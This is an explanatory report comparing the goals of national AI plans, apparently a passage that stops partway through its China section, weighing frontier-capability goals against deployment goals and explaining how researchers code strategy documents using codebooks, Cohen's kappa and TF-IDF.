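# Do national AI plans aim for the most capable models or for specific uses? How to measure it, and what it means for safety cooperation

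## What a national AI plan is, and the kinds of goal it can set

A national AI plan is a document in which a government sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence and what it will do to get it. Most plans cover many areas, including research funding, data centres, schools, hospitals, exports and safety rules. The government also has to decide, openly or not, what the plan is meant to achieve overall. It can aim for its country to have the most capable AI, or for particular uses of AI and their results.

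The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, states that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". A month later China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target for how widely AI is used. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which English-language writers usually call AI Plus, it promised that the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) "will exceed 70%" by 2027.

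The distinction is of interest largely because only one country at a time can have the most powerful systems, while any number can pass 70% adoption. Governments competing for the top position have reasons to hurry, keep their methods secret and suspect a rival who proposes slowing down. If they mainly want AI to work in factories and clinics, they all gain from knowing how it fails. This is the hopeful version of the argument, and it needs testing against what states have done.

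The distinction also matters for economic policy. *Differentiated strategies for governing AI*, a comparison of American, Chinese and European policy by economists at the Spanish bank CaixaBank, finds it unclear whether leading at the technological frontier will bring lasting income or whether competition will shift to spreading AI through key industries. A government that chooses the wrong goal could waste a lot of money.

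### Definitions

A *capability goal* sets a level of AI ability to reach or a lead to hold. The standard example is having the world's best models. These goals usually concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the target moves whenever a company releases a better one. Some politicians and companies also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, which makes the goal hard to check. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's current five-year plan, pointed out that the plan aims to "explore" AGI. Analysts disagree about how strong a commitment that word implies.

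A pledge to lead in AI, without saying in what, fits the definition only loosely. *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) reports that Chinese planners have pledged "extraordinary measures" to make the country a global leader in AI. They may mean leadership in models, factories or patents. The surrounding text sometimes makes the meaning clear, but where it doesn't, the phrase is weak evidence for any reading.

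On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). AI developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and some federal agencies still write "AI". So when officials announce a "race for Super Intelligence" on the government's new website, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, they mean a race for AI in general. Reading the phrase in the developers' sense would wrongly suggest that the government had set a goal of building AI beyond human ability.

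A *deployment goal* is a goal stated as a named use of AI, how widely people use it, or a result of its use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy; adoption is its use by a given firm, person or agency. A deployment goal can also be to lead the world in using AI. Immediately after demanding the most powerful systems, the White House adds that the country must "also lead the world in creative and transformative application" of them.

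An *outcome goal* is a deployment goal stated as a result in the world, such as higher output or fewer missed cancers. Many deployment goals do not specify such a result. China's industry ministry wants AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software firms by 2028, as ChinaTechNews reported in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The ministry could count a firm that installed a platform even if the firm's software did not improve. Outcome goals avoid that problem, but output rises and falls for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. China's State Council wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030 but gives no figure. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, recommends that the standards agency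 NIST help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.

An *enabling goal* supports both capability and deployment. The main one is compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, but chips, energy, data and skills also count. Nearly all of the second chapter of the US plan consists of enabling goals, such as those for chip plants, power grids and data centre permits. In AI Plus, the State Council lists better models alongside compute, data and talent under the heading "basic support capabilities". By the definitions above, better models are still a capability goal, though a mild one, because the plan sets no level or date and names no rival. The heading suggests that the State Council wants better models largely for applications, but that motive shouldn't decide the category.

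*Governance goals* concern safety, ethics and regulation. They are a separate category because a government can hold them whether it aims for the most capable models or for specific uses. The White House wants research into how models work internally and how to control them, and the State Council wants AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Governance goals can also loosen regulation. The first recommendations in the US plan are about removing "red tape", so a long list of governance goals does not show that a government wants strict rules.

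Testing is also hard to classify, because it can serve more than one goal. The State Council wants systems for assessing models so that developers can improve them, which is capability work. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, lists a joint American and British assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That assessment is governance, because the two governments were looking for danger.

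A single sentence can also set two goals. In the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission says it wants to develop AI algorithms further and to "leverage their adoption in the EU's strategic sectors". Recording both goals is the fair approach.

### Three hard cases

The EU has 19 "AI factories", hubs linked to Europe's supercomputers where researchers and start-ups can get computing power, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. One team could use such a supercomputer to train a large model and another could use it to spot crop disease, so a national supercomputer is an enabling goal unless the government ties it to something more specific. If ministers promise one to train a model that rivals the world's best, they have set a capability goal and the supercomputer is the means, whereas promising one so that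 hospitals can read scans faster sets a deployment goal.

The EU is planning much larger "AI gigafactories". A machine big enough for frontier training is some evidence of frontier ambitions, but it is evidence from spending, so it belongs with the evidence on budgets.

A home-grown language model for public services is harder to classify, because it combines domestic training, local languages and a specific use. Suppose a government pays for a model trained in its own country and its own languages, so that citizens can deal with the tax office by voice. India's government funds home-grown models partly with such uses in mind. The goal depends on what ministers would accept as success. If they would be content with a model that is mediocre by world standards but lets the tax office work in a dozen languages, the goal is deployment.

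"Home-grown" describes who controls a model, not how capable it is. Governments that want a home-grown model want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The EU's Apply AI Strategy also aims to reduce dependence on non-EU technology providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). This independence is best treated as an enabling goal, because a country can use it to pursue frontier models or to keep its services running. If the government also says the model must match the world's best, that is a separate capability goal, which politicians are quite likely to add at a launch event.

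On exports, the White House wants to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". By the definitions used here, this is a deployment goal, since success means that people abroad use the systems. It doesn't require the exported models to be the best, and a cheap, adequate model might sell better.

The reasoning behind export targets, however, is competitive. On the White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. A ministry abroad that builds its services on American models is unlikely to switch to Chinese ones soon. Export targets are therefore deployment goals that involve the same rivalry as capability goals, and they are the main reason not to treat "deployment" as a synonym for "cooperative".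 China's State Council raises the same difficulty in friendlier language when it calls AI "an international public good" and offers to help countries of the Global South build up their AI. Any tally should count use at home and use abroad separately.

### A plan and a country's total effort

Private firms build most frontier models, so a government can pursue the frontier without paying for it. The United States comes close to doing this. The White House describes the federal task as creating "the conditions where private sector-led innovation can flourish". In practice that means lighter rules, faster permits for data centres, government purchases of commercial AI, and controls on the export of advanced chips to rivals. Someone who looked only for federal spending on frontier models might miss Washington's capability goal, even though Washington states it prominently.

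In China the state does more. CaixaBank Research describes it as coordinator, regulator, financier and customer, though it credits private companies with putting the past decade's technical progress to use. A Chinese plan can focus on uses while Chinese firms try to build the strongest models they can. CaixaBank Research also cites estimates that about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, around 20% in China and 5% in the EU. These estimates are by country, and private companies own much of the hardware.

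Diffusion can also happen before a government plans for it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the DigiChina collection, cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. The Chinese government writes more about spreading technology than the American government does, but American firms reached their higher rate mostly by buying services from other American firms.

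Governments may well write most about what they lack. CADE's *Commission sets out AI Continent Action Plan to scale Europe's AI capacity* presents the EU's plan as a response to the gap between Europe's lead in regulation and its slow uptake of AI. The US already has the strongest models, and the White House names slow adoption in large organisations as the bottleneck. If this pattern holds, the space that officials give to a goal reflects their worries as well as their ambitions, and is a poor measure of their country's strength.

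The officials behind a plan do not speak for a whole government for long. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wrote the US plan. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that had split into camps by October 2026. Sacks was among those wary of any regulation that might slow model development, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models.

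### The main documents

The six cases are the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom, India and the Gulf states (represented by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia).

| Case | Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan | July 2025 | White House | Recommendations to federal agencies; not law | No end date |
| China | AI Plus | August 2025 | State Council | Instruction to ministries and provinces; not a statute | 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
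| China | 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | National People's Congress | Passed by the legislature; mostly guidance | 2026–2030 |
| EU | AI Continent Action Plan | April 2025 | European Commission | Policy communication; not law | No single end date |
| EU | Apply AI Strategy | October 2025 | European Commission | Policy communication; not law | No single end date |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | An adviser's recommendations, which ministers accepted; not law | Mainly to 2030 |
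| India | IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | Union Cabinet | Spending programme with cabinet approval | Five years |
| UAE | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 | 2019 | UAE Cabinet | Government strategy; not law | 2031 |
| Saudi Arabia | National Strategy for Data and AI | 2020 | Saudi Data and AI Authority | Government strategy; not law | 2030 |

Hardly any of this can be enforced in court. The Chinese five-year plan has the highest standing. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the plan, says it sets out "the strategic intentions of the state". Triolo thinks such plans long ago became high-level guidance. The legislature did not vote on AI Plus, but the State Council addressed it to every province and ministry, and Chinese officials have strong reasons to act on instructions from that level.

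The US plan depends on other instruments, chiefly executive orders. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January 2026 hearing, lists informing future legislation as one purpose. In the EU, the binding text is a separate law, the AI Act, and neither of the Commission's two strategies came with new legislation.

The White House's strategy page still presented the 2025 US plan as national policy in October 2026. A presidential task force then had 120 days to draft recommendations, a deadline that should fall in early 2027, so a new plan could come soon.

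China's leaders have kept AI Plus in place while issuing new policy documents. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for its full implementation in a joint policy on the wider economy, summarised in Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026). In November planning officials said they would deepen it through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

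The EU's Apply AI Strategy sits under its AI Continent Action Plan. The OECD's *EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2026), a catalogue entry updated in July, treats the plan as the strategy's parent, and Interoperable Europe's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan* (2026) describes the strategy as the means of putting the plan's objectives into practice. The British government published a progress report on its plan in January 2026, and India's mission is about halfway through its five years.

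The Gulf strategies are the oldest in the table, and both predate ChatGPT. Their target dates have not yet passed, but Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, in 2025, and the UAE has moved into very large data centres with American partners. The strategy texts are therefore an unusually weak guide to the two countries' current aims, and what their state companies buy and build deserves more weight.

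## How researchers turn strategy documents into data

A careful reader can sort the goals of one plan by hand, but over six plans, or seventy, readers tire and start to remember the passages that fit what they expected to find. Researchers usually address this with content analysis, in which they sort passages into defined categories by fixed rules so that they can count the results and someone else can repeat the work. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), which compares the AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies, adopts a textbook definition of the method as "systematic and replicable". Another team should be able to get similar numbers from the same documents, because otherwise the numbers reflect only one reader's impressions.

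### From documents to counts

Researchers start by choosing documents. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories for any document that was strictly about AI and covered the whole country. They found that 95 countries had one. After dropping texts that were unavailable or not in English, they had 74 national strategies, and they added three regional ones (the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic group). Their rule is clear and easy to repeat, but it excludes plans that cover AI as one subject among several, such as China's current five-year plan.

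Researchers then write a codebook, a list of categories with a definition of each, rules for what to include and leave out, and sample passages. Some teams write it before they read the documents, and others build it from what they find. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, combined the two approaches by taking eight objectives from earlier research, trying them on some of the documents and adding four more. Faveri and Bhasin built their whole codebook from reading the strategies, which makes it less likely that they missed a common theme. When the question is already set, such as whether a plan aims at capability or deployment, it is safer to write the categories first, because categories drawn from the documents may not include that distinction.

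Researchers then split the text into units, which can be sentences, paragraphs, separate commitments or whole documents. Smaller units keep more detail but lead to more disagreement about where a goal begins and ends. Since one sentence can contain two goals, the codebook also needs a rule on whether a unit can have two codes.

Coders read each unit and assign it a category, or code. Faveri and Bhasin copied the supporting words into a spreadsheet next to each code so that others could check the decision. They then reduced every strategy to a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each code that appeared anywhere in it. This stops a long document from outweighing a short one, but a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter. Counting every passage instead gives a high score to a government that repeats a slogan on every page.

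Azin and Zandhessami tried to address this by also grading how fully each strategy developed an objective, based on its prominence, implementation detail and funding. Ethical AI appeared in 85% of the strategies they studied, but often scored low for depth.

### Checking agreement: a Canadian example

Two people should code the same text separately before anyone counts the results. For example, two coders could classify the goals in Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 using the definitions of capability, deployment, enabling and governance goals given earlier. The government wants to raise AI adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034, create 250,000 jobs and build a public supercomputer.

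| Goal | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034 | Deployment | Deployment |
| 250,000 jobs | Deployment | Deployment |
| Public supercomputer | Enabling | Capability |

The adoption target is easy to classify. The jobs target is an outcome goal, and therefore a deployment goal, if the jobs come from using AI. Jobs in building models would be harder to classify. The coders disagree about the supercomputer. Coder A thinks it could serve either a hospital or a model developer, while Coder B thinks a government wouldn't buy one unless it wanted to train powerful models.

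They agree on two goals out of three, or 67%. That figure flatters them, because two people who both use the label "deployment" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used every category as often as before. To calculate Pₑ, coder A's share of units in each category is multiplied by coder B's share, and the products are added together.

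Both coders put two-thirds of the goals under deployment, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Only A used the enabling category and only B used capability, so those two products are zero. Pₑ is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44, and kappa is (0.67 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Azin and Zandhessami treat 0.7 as the minimum, so the Canadian coding would not meet that threshold.

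The result depends on the categories as well as the coders. If outcome goals had their own category, the two coders would still disagree only about the supercomputer, but they would be expected to agree less often by chance, so Pₑ would fall to 2/9 and kappa would rise to 0.57. Documents with most of their goals in one category cause more trouble. If a longer plan had 20 goals, and both coders marked the same 19 as deployment and split over the last one as before, they would agree 95% of the time. Kappa would be only 0.49, because chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. The low score is reasonable because the disputed goal is the only one that could show an interest in frontier models.

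Three goals are far too few for a reliable kappa. If coder B changed his mind about the supercomputer, kappa would rise from 0.4 to 1. He should change it under the rule for national supercomputers given earlier, which a good codebook would include. Researchers should still publish the kappa from before the discussion. Azin and Zandhessami label theirs as initial scores, 0.78 for identifying objectives and other components and 0.72 for grading the links between them, and they sent hard cases to a third researcher. Albous and colleagues also report 0.78, from two coders who worked on the whole set of documents.

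With the dispute settled, the three Canadian goals count as two deployment goals, one enabling goal and no capability goals. If the coders had adopted coder B's label, one of the three would have counted as a capability goal.

High agreement between coders does not make a category useful. Two coders can label every passage on "leadership in AI" the same way without recording what the government wants to lead in.

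### Four studies and their categories

None of four recent studies separates capability goals from deployment goals in its results, but Azin and Zandhessami record enough detail for someone else to attempt it. They list twelve objectives and sort eleven of them into four groups. Economic transformation includes economic competitiveness (in 95% of strategies), scientific leadership (90%) and industrial digitalisation (75%). Societal applications include public-sector transformation (70%), workforce development (65%) and social welfare (55%). Governance frameworks cover ethical AI (85%), rules for AI (60%) and data (50%), and global positioning covers international collaboration (65%) and national security (45%). The twelfth objective, environmental sustainability, has no group or percentage.

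The economic group includes both governments that want the best AI laboratories in the world and governments that want robots in their car plants, so it doesn't separate capability goals from deployment goals. Looking at each objective separately helps somewhat. Scientific leadership is the closest to a capability goal, though it may mean journal papers and professors more than powerful models. Industrial digitalisation and public-sector transformation are deployment goals. But most governments mention all three, and a list of mentions doesn't show which they would give up last.

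The sample is also old. Azin and Zandhessami describe it as "15-20" strategies, and their list has 20, dated from March 2017 to September 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Their claim that strategies from 2021 to 2025 have more balanced objectives is based on three documents from Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom, all from 2021. The study is a reasonable guide to what governments wrote in the first wave of AI planning, but it is a poor guide to what they want now.

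Faveri and Bhasin studied 74 strategies, a much larger and newer set. They found support for national AI research in 71, ethical use in 68, building capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights was a goal in 23 and national security in 15.

Four governments in five have the goal "Become an AI Leader", but this figure does not measure how many aim to build the most capable models. The codebook's more specific codes under that heading include innovation, sustainability, international cooperation and becoming a regional leader, and none of them refers to what models can do. Faveri and Bhasin cite Kenya's wish to be Africa's leading AI hub as one of these ambitions.

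The same codebook also covers deployment poorly, but for a different reason. Faveri and Bhasin classify public-sector adoption as an approach, meaning a way of reaching some other goal, and they have no code for adoption by private firms. Canada's 60% target, the most precise goal of the three, would not clearly fit any of their codes.

Faveri and Bhasin also raise the explanation that governments copy each other, which would make a strategy's wording weaker evidence of its government's ambition. Strategies by African Union members closely follow the Union's own, and the two researchers suggest that governments with little capacity to write AI policy use the regional document as a blueprint. More generally, they think early movers such as Canada, China and Finland set the language that later strategies adopted. If so, a promise to lead in AI may now be little more than a convention of these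 documents.

Their evidence that strategies are growing more alike is weaker than their evidence on what the strategies contain. They plotted yearly totals, and 18 of the 74 strategies came out in 2019, so that year stands out for every popular theme, as they note. Percentages would not have helped much, since there were only three strategies in 2017.

Neither of these studies can show how a whole document balances its themes. Antoine and Chalmers tried to do this in *How countries write their AI futures*, published in the LSE Business Review in May 2026. They scored the latest strategy of each of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their scoring does not depend on particular keywords, so two governments can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary.

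From the eight scores they built two scales. One runs between talk of ethics and regulation and talk of growth and innovation. The other, which they call functional emphasis, measures how much of the text is about growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. They then let a clustering method, which groups items with similar scores, sort the countries:

- The largest group balances its themes but leans towards ethics and regulation, and it includes France, Germany, Canada and Saudi Arabia.
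- The United States is in a growth-oriented group with the United Kingdom, Brazil, Italy and Sweden.
- China is with India, Japan and Singapore in a group that stresses the economy and public services.
- A small group, including the United Arab Emirates and Finland, says little about any of the eight themes.

Antoine and Chalmers use this to argue persuasively against dividing the world into American, European and Chinese models of AI policy. EU members are spread across several groups, and it would be hard to describe Japan as following China. They split up these policy models because they separate how governments want to govern AI from what governments want it to achieve, which is close to the distinction at issue here. But they don't examine what governments want AI to achieve in any more detail. Their functional emphasis scale adds innovation and public services together, so a government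 that wanted the most powerful models and one that wanted shorter hospital waits could get the same score. China and Scotland score almost the same on this scale.

### Weighing words with TF-IDF

Researchers can also let a computer compare the words. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", gives a word a high weight if it is common in one document and rare in the others. In its usual form there are two parts:

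- TF = the number of times the word appears in the document ÷ the total number of words in the document
- IDF = ln(the number of documents ÷ the number of documents containing the word), where ln is the natural logarithm

The weight is TF × IDF. Suppose a 10,000-word strategy mentions supercomputers 20 times and is one of two strategies, out of six, that mention them. TF is 0.002 and IDF is ln(6/2), about 1.10, so the weight is 0.0022. If all six strategies used the word "economy", its IDF would be ln(6/6) = 0, so its weight would be zero however often it appeared.

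Albous and colleagues applied a simplified version to the ethical principles in the six Gulf strategies, scoring TF as 1 if a strategy mentions a principle and 0 if it does not. All six mention privacy, so its IDF is zero. Five mention accountability (0.18), three mention human oversight (0.69) and only Qatar's mentions benefit to humanity (1.79). These figures measure how unusual a principle is, so privacy's zero does not mean that Gulf governments don't care about it. Albous and colleagues also read the figures as measures of rarity, and warn that word frequencies may overstate some terms.

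Their arithmetic contains mistakes. When they introduce the formula, they leave out the logarithm, which would give privacy a score of 1 instead of 0. Their average weights don't match either version of the formula. Averaged over six strategies, human oversight should score about 0.35, not the printed 0.58, and benefit to humanity should score 0.30, not 1.79. These mistakes don't affect the counts of how many governments mention each principle, which are more useful anyway.

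TF-IDF is badly suited to comparing goals because it gives zero weight to ambitions that every government shares. If every government wanted to lead in AI, the comparison would leave that goal out.

The four studies compare as follows.

| Study | Documents | Method | Kappa | Separates capability from deployment goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azin and Zandhessami | 20 national strategies, 2017–2021 | Two coders, twelve objectives | 0.78 and 0.72 | Not in its groups; roughly possible from single objectives |
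| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national and 3 regional strategies, 2017–2025 | Each code present or absent | None reported | No |
| Albous and colleagues | 6 Gulf strategies, 2018–2024 | Two coders, plus TF-IDF | 0.78 | No |
| Antoine and Chalmers | Latest strategy of each of 56 countries | Scores on eight themes, then clustering | None reported | No |

### When the words change and the aim does not

Keyword counts are reliable only when words keep their meaning, and "Super Intelligence" changed meaning when the US government adopted it as the new name for AI. President Trump's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not statutes, Giella reports. The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions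 for human-defined objectives, including an ordinary spam filter.

A researcher who treats "superintelligence" as a sign that a government wants AI beyond human ability would find few examples in federal documents before the order and thousands afterwards. A chart of these counts would suggest that Washington had adopted that goal within a few weeks, when it had only renamed the subject. TF-IDF would make the error worse. If only the American documents in a set of six used the word, it would get the highest possible IDF and look like the most distinctive feature of American policy. Researchers who collect documents by searching for "artificial intelligence" would begin to miss federal texts.

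Find-and-replace would not fully repair the data, because people are following the order unevenly. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its programme for AI supply chains, uses both terms, according to Giella, and half of the 12 Energy Department projects in a recent announcement still have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term, and companies still use "superintelligence" in their own sense. The sensible rule is to treat "AI" and "super intelligence" as one term in federal executive documents dated from 29 September 2026 and keep the original wording everywhere else. This rule may need revising, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

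The order praises AI's "rapidly advancing capabilities" as a reason for the new name. A human coder would notice that this sentence praises AI but sets no goal.

Ordinary words cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Albous and colleagues' table of quotations illustrating Gulf ambitions for "AI leadership" includes one from Bahrain about "the vision of Bahrain's leadership to employ modern technologies", where "leadership" means the country's rulers. Saudi Arabia's entry includes the phrase "utilizing and exporting Data & AI", which describes a goal of deployment at home and abroad, but the table lists research and development as the field in which the country might lead.

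Scores for whole themes are open to a related mistake, since they measure how much a plan discusses a theme, not whether it supports or opposes it. Antoine and Chalmers label the American group "Climate + Data". The US plan does mention climate change, but it recommends that the standards agency NIST remove references to it from its guidance on AI risk.

### Which document, in which language

Antoine and Chalmers used the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 to place the United States on their map. They say the administration's shorter, more targeted legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere. The Action Plan is meant to cover everything the government does about AI, while the recommendations are meant to persuade Congress to pass particular laws. Comparing the recommendations with China's AI Plus would mostly measure the difference between two kinds of document.

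MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify roughly 1,000 documents from the AGORA database by the risks, sectors and actors they cover. A model can classify far more documents than two research assistants can, but MIT warns that the collection consists mostly of American, English-language and federal documents, so patterns in it reflect those origins. Adding more documents of the same kind would not make the results more representative of the world.

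It isn't always clear whether a country has an AI strategy. Albous and colleagues code one for Bahrain but also note that the country lacks a comprehensive strategy. Faveri and Bhasin list Bahrain's strategy as existing but inaccessible.

Language affects which governments' strategies researchers include. Faveri and Bhasin report leaving out 11 strategies that were not in English, though their appendix lists 20 in other languages, including six Latin American strategies in Spanish. They acknowledge that their results may miss goals specific to those countries. Albous and colleagues instead had professional translators put the Arabic documents into English, had others translate the results back for comparison, and kept a glossary of key terms in both languages. They used software to read text from images for about 17% of the material, and estimate that it made errors in less than 5% of cases.

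Translating a text back into its original language is a good way to detect lost meaning but a poor way to detect ambiguity. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", which sounds like a very ambitious capability goal, or as "general-purpose AI", which could describe a chatbot already on sale. Translating either English version back could well produce the same Chinese phrase, so the check would miss the ambiguity. For such passages, researchers need to code from the original, or at least record both readings and show how the count changes with each.

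## What the six sets of plans say they want

Governments usually state their overall aim in a sentence near the start of a plan and then list their objectives. Ministers write the aim for the public and the objectives mostly for the officials who carry them out, so the two don't always match.

### The United States

The White House opens the AI Action Plan with "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It doesn't say there which part of AI the country should dominate, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of a capability goal. The first chapter is clearer. In it, the White House calls for both the most powerful systems and leadership in applying them, then explains that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". This suggests that officials value powerful models mainly for what people do with them, at least in the economy.

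The plan has 30 objectives in three chapters. This table sorts them by type, and the number after each objective gives its position in its chapter.

| Type | Innovation | Infrastructure | Diplomacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Science of AI (9) | None | None |
| Keeping rivals behind | Protecting American innovations (14) | None | Chip export enforcement (3), loopholes in chip-making controls (4), matching controls by allies (5) |
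| Deployment | Adoption (4), manufacturing (6), AI in science (7), government use (12), military use (13) | None | Exports to allies (1) |
| Enabling | Open-source models (3), workers (5), scientific datasets (8) | Permits (1), power grid (2), chip plants (3), secure data centres (4), skilled workers (5) | None |
| Governance | Cutting regulation (1), free speech in frontier models (2), interpretability and control (10), evaluations (11), fake media in court (15) | Infrastructure cybersecurity (6), secure design (7), incident response (8) | Chinese influence in international bodies (2), testing frontier models (6), biosecurity (7) |

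Only one goal, advancing the science of AI, directly concerns more capable AI. Four others aim to stop rivals from catching up, by guarding American inventions and restricting exports of chips and the machines that make them. Keeping a lead can also be a capability goal, so these four arguably belong with the first. That makes five capability goals out of 30, along with six deployment goals, eight enabling goals and 11 governance goals.

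Another coder might classify a few of them differently. Open-source models could count as deployment, because the White House hopes that businesses abroad will build on American ones. Research into how models work could count as capability, because developers can use it to improve their models. Neither change would make capability the largest group.

Companies, not federal agencies, build the American models, so counting the plan's objectives understates U.S. interest in the frontier. The plan's opening pages are a better guide to that interest.

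Since 2025 the administration has written more about security. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the phrase "global AI dominance" but is mostly about protecting government and private computer systems. One of its stated policies is to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". This phrase refers to what the country can do with AI, so it is better labelled a deployment goal, although a keyword count would record it as a capability goal. The order also directs agencies to develop a classified test for deciding when a model's hacking ability calls for special handling. This part treats high capability as a danger to manage, so its goal is governance.

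The administration's proposals to Congress are even further from the language of a race. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), its legislative framework of March 2026 covers protecting children, strengthening communities, supporting creators, defending free speech, enabling innovation and preparing the workforce. Most of these are governance goals, and none is to have the best models. Congress cannot put a country in first place by passing a law, so a legislative framework may be the least likely document to state that ambition.

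### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, and called it the Super Intelligence Force after his new official term for AI. He said its task is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. Leading the world in AI is a capability goal only in the loose sense. Improving lives would be an outcome goal, but it is too general to check.

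Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

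At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and started a 120-day clock, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
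- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- the control of models and accountability for what they do.

The Force has three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). A working group will also implement the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge by the heads of six AI companies in September to strengthen internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. According to the White House's account, which Bloomberg reported and Stan cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), nobody discussed new laws or rules at the meeting.

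All of this is governance work. The Force has no committee for improving models or for getting more firms to use them, and it will report workforce and economic effects to the Department of Labor. Its leaders treat the goal of leading the world mainly as a limit on how far the safety work can go. Clayton said the Force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor told Curi that "we need to win" and that Trump's orders were to avoid holding up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path.

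Trump's announcement did not name a rival, but Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, lists a "durable edge over China" among the Force's goals in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). This is his interpretation, but it fits the White House's 2025 plan, which names China repeatedly. He also expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a body to regulate themselves, and the Force to check whether that body's standards would weaken the American position against China. If he is right, the United States will judge its safety rules partly by a capability goal.

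### China

China's AI Plus plan, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), instead calls for the "broad and deep integration of AI" into every industry and every part of social life. China could reach this deployment goal without having the best models.

The State Council then lists six fields, in this order: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The first five are deployment goals. "Governance" here mostly means officials using AI to run the country, so it counts as deployment despite its name. Global cooperation covers both the use of Chinese AI abroad and international rules, so it should have both labels.

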